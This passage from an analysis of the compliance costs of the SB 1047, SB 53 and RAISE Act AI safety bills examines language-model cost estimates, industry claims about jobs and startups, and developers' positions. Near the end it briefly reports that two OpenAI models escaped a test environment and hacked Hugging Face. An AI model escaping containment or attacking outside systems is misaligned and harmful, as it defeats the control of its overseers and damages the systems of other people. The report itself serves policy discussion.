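Compliance costs are partly administrative, such as preparing the paperwork a rule requires, and partly substantive, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) draws this distinction from OECD guidance. Nearly everything in Claude's list is administrative. Claude mentioned the bill's ban on risky releases as an operational risk but gave no hours for it, and the list did not include building the safeguards that the bill required.

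Claude's estimate also likely omits testing. The 200 to 300 hours of technical work are for developing the protocol, including describing the tests, and the hours for records cover writing down the results, but no line covers running the tests. Five people working on dangerous-capability tests for ten weeks would work 2,000 hours, more than the low end of Claude's line items for the entire first year. The audit line covers staff time for choosing an auditor, preparing material and redacting the report, but not the auditor's fee.

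These omissions make the estimate too low as a measure of all the work of meeting the law's standards. It could still be too high as a measure of incremental cost, because Claude stated no baseline and many of its tasks assume a company starting from nothing. For example, Claude allowed 40 to 60 hours to set up a platform for publishing the protocol, which a company that already publishes a safety framework would not need. Rinehart quotes the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote that the bill "will not require many changes" at most AI companies. If Bores is right, most of the hours in Claude's list are for work that developers were already doing.

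Claude's schedule also seems to assume a slow start. It puts writing the protocol in months four to six and the first full compliance cycle in months ten to twelve. The version of the bill Claude read would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law and required a protocol before any deployment. A developer that had no protocol and followed this schedule could not have lawfully released a new frontier model for weeks or months after the bill took effect.

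Claude's estimate does not vary with the number of models the company releases or the number of incidents it must report. The role in the prompt may also have affected the total. A compliance officer's job is to make sure nothing gets missed, so a model playing one may list more tasks than a model playing a chief financial officer. Rinehart did not report how much the answers changed with the wording of the prompt.

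The hour estimates may also become outdated quickly, because they assume that people do the work. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future AI systems to automate many compliance tasks, including filing transparency reports, designing staff training, and corresponding with regulators. Several lines in Claude's estimate are for tasks like these. O'Keefe and Frazier also think that some regulations will remain costly after much of the compliance work is automated, and they consider physical tasks, such as guarding a data centre, the hardest to automate.

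### Testing the method on other rules

Rinehart had first tried the method on rules for which governments had already published hour estimates. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok with official figures for three requirements. Two came from California's privacy regulations, which would require businesses to assess the risks of some uses of personal data and let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions. The third was a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, had proposed for companies with the most compute-intensive AI models or very large computing clusters.

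| Requirement | Official (hours) | Claude (hours) | Grok (hours) | ChatGPT (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessment, first year | 120 | 400 to 580, with Grok | 400 to 580, with Claude | 90 to 250 |
| Privacy risk assessment, later years | 18 to 36 | 150 to 240, with Grok | 150 to 240, with Claude | 40 to 150 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240 to 360 | 450 to 640 | 480 to 730 | 80 to 300 |
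| Federal reporting rule, first year | 333 | 1,140 | 380 | 280 |

For the first year of the privacy risk assessment, Claude's and Grok's estimates were three to five times the official figure. Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" and that officials were systematically underestimating them. The table supports this for Claude and, less strongly, for Grok. ChatGPT's range for the risk assessment includes the official 120 hours, and its figures for the other two requirements are mostly or entirely below the official ones. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) later wrote more cautiously that the models were usually close to the official figures for the first year and tended to be much higher for later years.

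The estimates differ more in later years, mainly because of an assumption. The economists who prepared California's estimate assumed that each later year would cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first. For the risk assessment, Claude's and Grok's later-year figures were roughly 40 percent of their first-year figures. Neither percentage came from observing what companies do once a rule is in place.

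The official per-company figure for the federal rule is partly Rinehart's own calculation. The bureau estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for all companies required to report, and expected between zero and 15 of them. Rinehart divided 5,000 by 15 to get 333 hours each. Using the largest possible number of companies gives the lowest possible figure for each one. If only five companies had to report, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each, and Claude's estimate of 1,140 would look close to the official figure.

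### Why the gap does not show who is right

In March 2025 no company had experience complying with these requirements. California's privacy agency had not finalised its regulations, and the federal rule was still a proposal. Rinehart was therefore comparing one set of forecasts with another. When officials predict 120 hours and a model predicts 500, the officials' estimate may be too low, the model's may be too high, or both may be wrong.

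The official figures are not a firm standard either. California's economists arrived at 120 hours after talking to people in the industry. For the automated-decision rule, they relied on their own understanding of how much the new requirements would change. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review of 200 federal estimates of paperwork time by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review found that one estimate had understated the burden by as much as $270 million and another had overstated it by more than 12 million hours. Errors that large are a good reason to distrust official estimates, but they go in both directions, so they do not suggest that a higher estimate is usually more accurate.

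Trade groups gave Claude's higher figure some indirect support. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Their members know the work better than an official does, but they also had a reason to emphasise the burden of a rule they would have to follow.

A language model's estimate may not be independent evidence, because it could partly repeat the official estimate, or the industry's objections to it, if either was in the training data. Rinehart was encouraged by a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. But they gave the models interviews with those people and then checked how well the simulations reproduced the people's actual attitudes and behaviour. Rinehart did not base his simulated compliance officers on interviews with real ones, and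 he had no recorded hours to check their estimates against.

A proper test would use an older rule for which companies had recorded the hours they spent complying. The researcher would have the models estimate those hours from the text of the rule alone, then compare the estimates with the records. The rule would need to be obscure enough that the models had not already learned how many hours compliance took. Until someone does this, the March comparison shows only that language models can produce estimates of the same general size as official ones.

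### Whether a wide range means an unpredictable law

The models' RAISE estimates did not converge, and Rinehart also argued from this that the law's costs could prove unpredictable in practice. His conclusion follows only if the models disagreed because of the law itself, and they could have disagreed for several other reasons.

Much of the spread in the estimates probably reflects differences between the models, because the same models come out high or low for very different laws. Claude gave the highest figure for the federal reporting rule. It also gave the highest overall estimate when Rinehart applied the method to AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, while Gemini gave the lowest in every category. In the March comparison, ChatGPT's first-year estimates were all lower than Claude's.

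The estimates also differ because of unstated assumptions and calculation errors, and would do so even if the bill were perfectly clear. In the AB 1018 exercise, Grok first estimated the cost for a company with two automated systems, so Rinehart had to adjust its answer to compare it with the others. Gemini gave no hours for the years when outside audits would begin, describing the time as too variable. Rinehart also marked places in the transcripts where a model had calculated incorrectly.

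The size of the spread also does little to support the argument. For the RAISE Act's first year, the highest estimate is 2.6 times the lowest. In the March comparison, the ratio was about 4 for the federal reporting rule, 6 for the privacy risk assessment and 9 for automated decisions. By Rinehart's reasoning, the RAISE Act would be the most predictable of the four in its first year. The estimates for its later years vary by a factor of 5.7, about the same as for the risk assessment.

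An experiment could separate these explanations. Asking one model the same question many times would show how much its answers vary by chance. Changing the size of the imaginary company would show the effect of the prompt, and changing one clause of the bill would show the effect of the law. Rinehart has written a script that runs many such prompts at once, with personas that differ in industry, resources, legal staff and knowledge of the law, so the experiment should take little work.

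Rinehart may still be right that the bill's costs were hard to predict. Terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards" left much for developers and courts to decide. But Claude assigned no hours to either term, so its estimate would have been the same under a strict or lenient reading.

### Other figures for a single company

Rinehart's estimate appears to be the only public one of a single developer's hours under the RAISE Act. Supporters of the bill have mostly described the burden without giving numbers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview with Bores, the host Nathan Labenz called the bill roughly the least burdensome regulation that could realistically pass. He expected it to cover between a high single-digit and a low double-digit number of companies. If it covered ten, Rinehart's range would come to 10,700 to 28,100 hours industry-wide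 in the first year, or about 5 to 14 full-time staff.

One dollar figure exists for the federal reporting rule, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations for AI models. According to Rinehart, Pundi X chief executive Peko Wan told the trade publication PYMNTS that companies might have to spend between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. The official estimate was 333 hours per company, so even the lower amount works out to more than $1,700 an hour. Wan must have assumed much more work or included costs other than staff time. Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments, and the rule probably would not have covered it. Rinehart does not report how Wan arrived at the figure.

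O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate by Trebbi and Zhang (2022) that an average US firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulation-related tasks. The top of Rinehart's first-year range is about 0.14 percent of the working hours of a company with 1,000 employees, or about a tenth of that share. The comparison is loose because it sets one law's hours against the labour costs of all regulation, but it suggests that paperwork on the scale the models estimated would be a minor expense for a company that size.

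Rinehart's articles on the method do not estimate hours for SB 1047 or SB 53, and the RAISE figures would need changes to apply to either bill. SB 1047 required yearly audits, as did the version of RAISE that Claude read, but it also required a shutdown capability and signed statements of compliance, which Claude had no reason to include in its estimates. For SB 53 as enacted, the audit hours would have to be removed, but the internal whistleblower channel would probably take more time each year than the 60 to 80 hours Claude allowed for New York's simpler employee protections.

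## Industry claims about startups, jobs and investment

Opponents of the three bills talked more about damage to the wider economy than about compliance hours. Trade associations and venture capital firms warned that AI companies would leave the state, that startups would lose funding, and that developers would stop releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download. The large dollar figures they cited measure the size of the AI industry, not how much a bill would shrink it.

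### The Encina study of SB 1047

Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) is the fullest attempt to quantify these warnings. The California Chamber of Commerce's foundation published the six-page analysis of SB 1047, and the Chamber led the business coalition against the bill. Encina concluded that substantial portions of California's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state" because of the bill, but said the loss was hard to quantify since the industry was so new.

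In the body of the study, Encina writes that other states could be attractive to Californian companies and that California could lose tax revenue. The conclusion changes "could" to "will", but Encina offers no evidence for the change.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| $27.4 billion | Private investment in Bay Area AI startups in 2023 | How much would have gone elsewhere |
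| 111,259 jobs, with $24.0 billion in wages | All Californian employment in one research category in 2023 | How many of the jobs were in AI, and how many were at risk |
| $1.86 billion | Estimated state income tax from those workers | The same |
| $17.6 billion | California's capital gains tax from all sources in 2023 | How much came from AI companies |
| 5,605 companies | Californian companies in AI, data, science and engineering, and software | How many would ever train a covered model |

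Encina chose the research category because many AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, fall under it. The category covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except biotechnology and nanotechnology, so it includes laboratories unrelated to AI. It may also miss AI staff at companies whose main business is something else, such as web search.

The tax figure comes to about $16,700 per worker. Encina seems to have multiplied the number of workers by the tax a single person would owe on the average wage of $215,968. The jobs, wages and tax figures all cover the same workers, so adding them would count the same activity more than once.

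To get from the size of an industry to the effect of a bill, an analyst needs two more numbers:

L = V × a × p

Here L is the expected loss, V is the size of the activity (such as $1.86 billion in yearly tax), and a is the share of that activity in companies the bill might drive out. The last variable, p, is how much the bill raises the chance that those companies close or leave, since some would do so anyway.

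Encina gives neither a nor p. If a were 5 percent and p were 2 percent, the expected loss of income tax would be about $1.9 million a year. If both were 50 percent, it would be $465 million. Even with the right values, this calculation would overstate the loss if some workers stayed in California and found other jobs there. CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* presents the totals as a glimpse of the "potential fallout" if the companies and jobs disappear, which amounts to setting both a and p at 100 percent.

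Encina's study also miscalculates the growth in capital gains tax, describing a rise from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion over ten years as 32 percent when it is about 132 percent. CalChamber Alert repeated the wrong figure. The error understates the growth, so it did not exaggerate the case against the bill, but it suggests that nobody checked the numbers closely.

Encina also gives two measures of California's share of AI hiring. In one, Bay Area companies accounted for 59 percent of AI job postings in the United States, while in the other the whole state had 15.31 percent. The first seems to count jobs by where the employer is based and the second by where the job is. If so, the location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to how many Californian jobs depend on the company.

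### New York's totals

Opponents of the RAISE Act used industry totals in the same way. R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) is a letter from eight organisations, including the Chamber of Progress, and one individual. The signatories wrote that New York had more than 2,000 AI startups, including 35 "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion), and more than $17 billion in funding. In a letter that appears in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), venture investors put funding for the city's AI companies since 2019 at over $27 billion and counted 40,000 "AI-ready" workers.

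Neither letter estimates how much of this the act would put at risk. If the act covered twelve companies, all of them New York startups, they would make up 0.6 percent of the 2,000. The act would affect most of the rest only indirectly, through the price or availability of the models they use.

By December 2025, the political action committee Leading the Future was running ads against the act that said it would "crush jobs", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

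### Which startups the thresholds would catch

Encina's argument that startups should worry came from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, asked whether the bill's $100 million threshold included data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, or the cost of a base model that someone else had trained. He argued that startups could not afford to work out the answers.

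The bill had already settled some of these questions. According to a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee, the threshold counted only the computing power used for training, so data and salaries were irrelevant. Midha's question about base models did point to a gap, because a company that fine-tuned a covered model with enough computing power came under the bill regardless of how much it spent. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* reports that the August amendments closed that gap by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

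Wiener (2024) replied to a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups". In a letter to the senator, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a16z answered that even early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. As evidence, it wrote that many had raised more than that from investors. But a startup can raise $100 million without spending it all on computing for one model. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them.

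The firm's argument about future models was stronger. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold computing power would have successors above the threshold in about 20 months.

The bill covered only models that exceeded both the computing and the cost threshold, so cheaper computing, which a16z also cited, would eventually have exempted a model trained with 10^26 operations. The proposed regulator could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, so a startup that trained its own model would still have been covered only if it spent more than that on the model.

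SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no training-cost threshold, so cheaper computing will bring more small companies past 10^26 operations. These companies will owe few duties until their revenue exceeds $500 million. The California Assembly's floor analysis quotes SB 53's sponsors as saying that the bill would impose "no burden on smaller companies", which is a slight overstatement. The same analysis includes a letter in which Chamber of Progress attacks SB 53 for a $100 million computing-cost threshold that is not in the bill.

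### What startups might pay

Midha called SB 1047 a "regressive tax" on innovation, meaning that the same paperwork takes up a larger share of a small company's resources. Rinehart's highest first-year estimate for RAISE, 2,810 hours, would take up 2.7 percent of a year's working time at a company with 50 employees, but less than 0.03 percent at one with 5,000. In its letter, a16z said that startups spend most of their money on computing and would have to hire expensive outside lawyers. It was especially worried about a yearly certification that company officers would have had to sign under penalty of perjury.

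This is a sound argument against SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which applied regardless of a developer's revenue, but a much weaker one against the current laws. Lawmakers had already partly addressed it in August 2024, when they amended SB 1047 to replace criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones and to require "reasonable care" from developers instead of "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

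The Assembly committee had already written in June that the bill "does not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models". Its reasons were that the bill applied only to models with more than $100 million of computing, that the risk assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do, and that the shutdown duty covered only models under a developer's control. The committee offered no cost figure either, so its view is a judgement about the bill's text rather than an estimate.

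Most startups build products on other companies' models, so they could bear costs even if a law doesn't apply to them. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, more than 140 companies, including firms in healthcare and finance, signed a Y Combinator letter against SB 1047. Few of them were likely to train a covered model, but developers could raise prices, delay releases or withdraw models they relied on.

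Higher prices are the least plausible of these. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue spent $5 million on compliance and passed all of it on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.05 percent. Delay is a more serious concern. New York's venture investors argued that qualified independent auditors were so scarce that the RAISE Act's yearly audits would hold up development and give an unproven auditing industry power over products. But a yearly audit need not delay any particular release, and the legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the act.

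The investors' argument would have been stronger against the June 2024 version of SB 1047. From 2028, that version would have required developers to get an accredited auditor's certificate before using a covered model commercially or releasing it. A shortage of auditors could have blocked a launch. The final bill dropped that condition.

A court-ordered shutdown was the worst case for a startup that depended on a covered model. In its letter, a16z pointed out that the Attorney General could ask a court to order a model shut down or deleted, which would cut off every business built on it. The June version of the bill allowed such an order only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Neither the amended RAISE Act nor SB 53 bans risky releases, so developers have less legal reason to hold a model back.

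### A patchwork of state laws

a16z had shifted its emphasis by the time Newsom signed SB 53. In Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, concedes that the law has "thoughtful provisions" for startups but objects that it regulates how companies develop the technology. He told Reuters, in remarks that Industry Insider — California reprinted, that the biggest danger was the precedent, since other states might follow and leave startups with "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes".

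Separate state laws would be a serious cost if the states set different thresholds. A startup below California's threshold could be above another state's, and would have to read 50 laws to find out. If every state copied California's revenue threshold, most startups would have few duties anywhere, and large developers could reuse most of their documents.

Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for the city's technology companies, welcomed New York's alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture firms that includes a16z, had campaigned for a veto. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the network thanked Hochul for amendments that recognised the needs of small companies, but complained of a growing patchwork.

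### Open models

Developers of open models had the strongest objection to SB 1047. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that promotes open AI, pointed out that a developer loses control of a model once others download it. It asked how anyone could then carry out the full shutdown the bill required, and warned that the bill would freeze open AI development "at the 2024 level".

The June amendments partly addressed this by limiting the duty to derivatives that the developer controls. In its August letter, a16z objected that the limit applied only to derivatives, not to the original model. But the bill defined an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, so the duty does not seem to have covered a copy on a stranger's computer.

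Responsibility for what other people do with a model was a harder problem, as the Assembly committee itself explained. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing power as the minimum for a covered model, but a model can change with very little fine-tuning. The committee cited OpenAI as saying that its models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

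The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a range. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor fine-tuning and refuse suspicious requests, while an open developer has to foresee them before release. For some models, the only safe way to comply might have been to keep the weights private. Startups that used free models would then have had to pay for closed ones or use older open ones. A group of free-market organisations called this a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open AI near the frontier in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*.

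The AI Alliance raised the same objection to the RAISE Act in 2025, warning that it would effectively block the release of frontier open models in New York. The 2026 amendment removed the act's ban on risky releases.

SB 53 never had the same effect on open models. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier version of the bill, says large open developers must publish a safety policy and report serious incidents, just as closed ones must. They can do both and still release their weights. In a joint letter with the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet, a technology trade association, asked lawmakers to state that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified its model. The California Assembly's September 2025 analysis reproduces the letter.

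### Trade secrets

In 2024, a16z warned that SB 1047 did not protect the confidential information in developers' reports, so a competitor could obtain it with a public records request. Under SB 53, incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. A developer may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

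In their joint letter, TechNet and its partner trade groups still objected that reporting on internal use every three months was unnecessary, and that hackers or foreign governments might steal the reports from the state. An exemption from public records requests does not prevent theft. SB 53 does require the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the reports to staff with a specific need to see them, but how well this works will depend on the office's security.

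The Chamber of Progress objected to the redaction rules, which require a developer to describe what kind of information it has removed and why. The group feared that the description could reveal business strategy or weaknesses in a model. The law requires this description only as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, which should prevent the most obvious leaks. The remaining work is mainly legal, since developers have to review each document, justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. In their letters, the groups did not estimate the cost of that work or the value of the secrets they feared losing.

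### Too heavy for small firms, or too light

Industry groups disagreed about how SB 53 treated small companies. TechNet and its partners complained in a letter that the bill focused on large developers "to the exclusion of" others whose models might be just as dangerous. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. Newsom's working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The Chamber of Progress objected instead that the bill put a heavy administrative burden on startups and smaller companies.

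Some organisations made both complaints about different bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association signed the letter objecting to SB 53's focus on large developers. In signing the RAISE letter four months earlier, it had warned that audits would burden "upstart" developers most. The two positions are compatible, since the original RAISE Act had no revenue threshold, but a legislature cannot fully satisfy both, because extending the duties to small developers would create the burden described in the RAISE letter.

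TechNet and its partners wanted a threshold based on a model's risk. Such a threshold might target dangerous models better, but it could be expensive for small firms, because a developer may have to test a model before it knows whether the law applies. Checking revenue and computing power costs much less.

Critics of SB 1047 also read its rules on derivative models in opposite ways. According to a16z, the bill would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* complained that the bill was too lenient on modified models and so discriminated against startups that trained their own. The text fits the Chamber's reading better, because most duties fell on the original developer unless someone else did a large amount of further training.

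### Leaving the state

To show that companies might leave California, a16z cited Tesla's move to Texas and Apple's $1 billion campus in North Carolina. It added that San Francisco and San Jose had both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. All of this happened before SB 1047 existed, so none of it was an effect of the bill. Encina's own figures also show that Bay Area startups received 52.6 percent of the world's private AI investment in 2023, so the state's reputation for heavy regulation had evidently not driven that money away.

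Wiener called the threat to leave California a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was based (Fortune, 2024). If he was right, moving the head office would have cost money without removing any of the duties. The firm disagreed, pointing out that the bill never mentioned doing business in California and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. On that reading, a developer could avoid the duties by moving. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) applied the firm's constitutional argument to later proposals in California and New York.

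The New York law covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a developer based elsewhere would have to stop offering those models to New Yorkers to escape it. The RAISE letter warned that companies might hesitate to deploy advanced tools there.

Companies sometimes withhold products because of regulation. In its 2024 letter, a16z noted that Apple and Meta had said they would keep some AI products out of the European Union. However, the article it cited about Apple attributed a possible delay to the EU's "big tech law", not to an AI safety law. A company deciding whether to withdraw from a state would weigh the cost of compliance against its profit there. For a large frontier developer, the duties in SB 53 would have to be very expensive to outweigh the profit from California.

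Now that SB 53 is in force, developers' behaviour can test these forecasts. A developer moving its head office to Texas would be weak evidence by itself, because taxes, wages and rents also affect such decisions. A developer selling a frontier model in other states but not in California would be much stronger evidence, especially if it named SB 53 as the reason.

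## What large developers said they already did

In their letters about the three bills, the largest AI developers argued about which duties they could accept and which level of government should set them. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose letters are public in full, gave no estimate of compliance costs in dollars or hours. But developers described what they already did, which helps establish the baseline for measuring incremental cost.

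### What "we already do this" can mean

A developer that says it already meets a proposed duty might mean that it does the activity, such as testing its models for dangerous abilities, or that it does the activity in the form the law requires, with the same contents, deadlines and recipients. Neither claim means that the developer accepts a penalty for failing to meet the duty.

A company whose published safety framework covers seven of the ten subjects in SB 53 would have to write three new sections, review the whole document every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It could now face a penalty of up to $1 million each time it violated its own framework, so it would probably also pay lawyers to check each commitment before publication. The company could truthfully say that it already had a framework and still face all of these costs. It could also oppose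 the law because of the penalty alone.

### Anthropic

Anthropic commented on SB 1047 in more detail than any other developer. On 23 July 2024, it told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only if lawmakers amended it (Anthropic, 2024). The company had applied its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two major product launches. It considered the policy "a reasonable burden" for any company with the resources to train a covered model. It wrote that most frontier companies already had a similar plan, naming OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish such frameworks.

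Anthropic used the phrase "a reasonable burden" to describe its own policy, not the bill. It objected to the form of several of the bill's duties even where it already did the underlying work. It tested its models, for example, but called it impractical to describe every test in reproducible detail before a training run that might last several months. It wanted 15 days to report a safety incident because it said a 72-hour deadline was "more likely to distract people trying to respond". It accepted whistleblower protection for a developer's own employees, but not for contractors' staff, who it thought might include anyone from data labellers to food vendors.

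Anthropic objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the state could sue a developer for inadequate safety measures before anything had gone wrong, and Anthropic did not want a state agency to decide in advance whether a developer's safety protocol was good enough. It proposed limiting such lawsuits to companies that failed to publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. It also proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if flaws in its protocol had materially contributed.

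The July letter also gives a rare indication of how much work it takes to write a framework. Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting and refining the policy, and applying it to a product for the first time still "uncovered many ambiguities". In Rinehart's exercise, Claude estimated 60 to 80 hours for coordinating a safety protocol with senior managers, which looks low by comparison. But Anthropic was writing the industry's first such policy, and later developers can borrow from published examples. Anthropic also finished drafting before any of the three bills could take effect, so that work is not an incremental cost of any of them.

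After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". It judged this "in light of the importance of averting catastrophic misuse", so "feasible" meant that the burden was worth bearing, not necessarily that it was small. It thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but was not certain. It still worried about the 72-hour deadline, the vague "reasonable care" standard that auditors would have to apply, and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. It expected these burdens to be manageable if officials applied the law judiciously.

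Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. In its letter of support, reproduced in the California Legislature's floor analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It cited its scaling policy and system cards as evidence, and wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. In its own announcement, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

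By that time, California had adopted much of what Anthropic had requested in July 2024, though not its liability proposal. SB 53 allows 15 days for most incident reports and leaves contractors out of the whistleblower rules. It lets developers choose the content of their safety measures and publish redacted documents. The claim about formalizing practices therefore applies to a bill close to the one Anthropic wanted, and is weak evidence of what SB 1047 would have cost.

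Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the bill, because it would require competitors to do work that Anthropic was already paying for. This is a reason to trust its description of its own practices more than its description of other companies'.

Several of Anthropic's objections to SB 1047 would also have applied to the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, including its objections to requiring detailed test records and to imposing penalties before any harm occurs. The 2026 amendment removed the test record requirement and cut the fines, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A developer that found such a deadline distracting in 2024 would have the same complaint about New York's law, though far fewer events now trigger the deadline.

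### OpenAI

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, the same day Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI wrote that its voluntary commitments to the White House had "reinforced our existing practices" and offered a way to standardize safety work across the industry. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters, and that states would compete with the federal government for the few people qualified to regulate them. It also repeated the warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

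OpenAI did not argue that it would struggle to do the testing. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. This is nearly right, except that OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing safety protocols. It did not object to the amount of work the protocols required.

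A year later, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California".

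In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) urged the state to exempt smaller developers from rules meant for large ones, writing that large firms "can absorb those costs", unlike many young companies. OpenAI conceded that large companies could afford to comply, but not that compliance was cheap. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could afford $20 million of duplicate paperwork and still have good reason to object to it.

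SB 53 includes only a small part of what OpenAI requested, the possibility of following a federal standard for incident reports. Signing the European code does not exempt a developer from any of SB 53's requirements. OpenAI can reuse the content of its European documents but must still publish and file what California requires.

Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 differ. *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), a survey of developers' positions by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists no public OpenAI stance on the bill itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against it. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could press for an alternative without formally opposing the bill. Nolan (2025) reports in *California governor signs landmark AI safety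 law* that when Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created a path towards harmonization with the federal government.

OpenAI went further in August 2026 and asked California to strengthen the law. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents while a model is still in development. It said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. SB 53 leaves the level of security to the developer, so this expense does not measure the cost of complying with the law. If California required similar safeguards, other developers might have to pay for them to comply.

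### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google opposed SB 1047 even though its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, already had a safety framework of the kind the bill would have required. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning to lawmakers that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". On SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the Future of Life Institute found opposition only from trade groups linked to Google, not from Google itself. A trade group represents many members, so its letter is weak evidence of what any one of them would have to spend.

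In a June 2024 letter to Wiener, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Yet a press release from Wiener's office, published by the California State Senate, lists Meta among the developers that had voluntarily committed to safety testing.

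Meta's two positions were compatible, because a company can run tests of its own design and still doubt that a court or regulator has any accepted way to judge whether they were good enough. This was a serious problem under SB 1047, which exposed developers to lawsuits over the adequacy of their precautions. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their tests and do what they said they would. Nolan reports that when Newsom signed it, Meta spokesperson Christopher Sgro said the company supported balanced regulation and called the law "a positive step in that direction".

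Microsoft also wrote to lawmakers about SB 1047, according to The Markup. The best available evidence of its practices comes from Anthropic, which named it as a company with a similar approach to safety, and from the RAISE Act's sponsors, who named it among the companies that had accepted the European code. Neither describes what Microsoft would have to change.

Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, supported SB 1047 in a post on X, but his support does not show that xAI already met the bill's requirements. The Future of Life Institute found no position from the company on SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

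The table summarizes these positions. Microsoft is missing because the institute's survey did not cover it.

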